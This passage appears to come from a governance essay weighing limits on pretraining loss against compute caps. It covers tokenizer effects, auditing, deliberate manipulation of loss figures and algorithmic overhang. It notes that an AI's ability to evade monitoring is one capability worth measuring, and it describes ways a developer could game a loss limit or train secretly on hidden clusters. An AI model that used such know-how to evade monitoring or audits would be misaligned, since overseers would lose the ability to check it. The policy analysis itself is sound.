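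*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of the first problem's size. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). By that estimate, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a limit has pushed companies to focus on later training. That shift would probably make the limit less effective than his estimate suggests.

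Kaplan's objections apply to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's wording already includes "other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover reinforcement learning, but each is harder to define than loss, and none can be measured before the model exists. Loss partly shares this second problem, because an inspector needs access to the model to check it. A limit on loss also does not address secret runs on hidden clusters.

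Companies' loss figures aren't comparable yet, partly because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52. A rule against training below 0.70 per token would stop the second company but not the first.

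This should be fixable. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI employees said the adjustment isn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. Ivanov's result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture, which suggests the choice of text may not matter much. Until there is a shared test, each company could at least commit to a limit measured on its own scale.

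Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that can never produce the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in the test. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not recognise a subtler one. A company could also alter the loss without meaning to cheat if it changed its training to improve the model, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

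Somebody also has to appoint the auditors. OpenAI said on 30 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, but The Rupture Brief notes that neither this essay nor Pachocki's names an outside verifier. Kaplan's reply does include independent evaluators inside the companies. Without them, a common limit would depend on each company checking its own compliance.

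### Methods that developers save for later

A limit on loss lets an algorithmic overhang build up, because companies could use the waiting time to improve their training methods, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply. A compute cap has the same effect if officials keep lowering it to offset each efficiency gain. Suppose they do this for two years, with threefold progress each year and a tenfold breakthrough on top. Training methods would then be 90 times as efficient as at the start. If officials restored the original cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could immediately train a model that would once have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

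Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. Companies can move chips back from safety work to capability research, and a finished model whose use they delay is ready the moment the delay ends. They rate a limit on loss as good but weaker than other proposals, and would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. Judging by their figures, a limit on loss would probably leave slightly less overhang than a limit on general capability, because developers can still use improvements in later training.

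One way to restrict the build-up is to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI, including for experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider what would count. The simplest definition covers all of an AI company's work, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves compute free for safety research and outside access. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, since companies will try to relabel it, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

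That last choice makes the rule practical, but it would let through many of the innovations in Barnett's study, perhaps including one as important as the transformer. A company could find a method in small experiments and still lack the compute to learn whether it works at full scale. That uncertainty is a real obstacle for a known developer, but it would matter less to someone with a hidden cluster, because a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is not much larger than the experiments.
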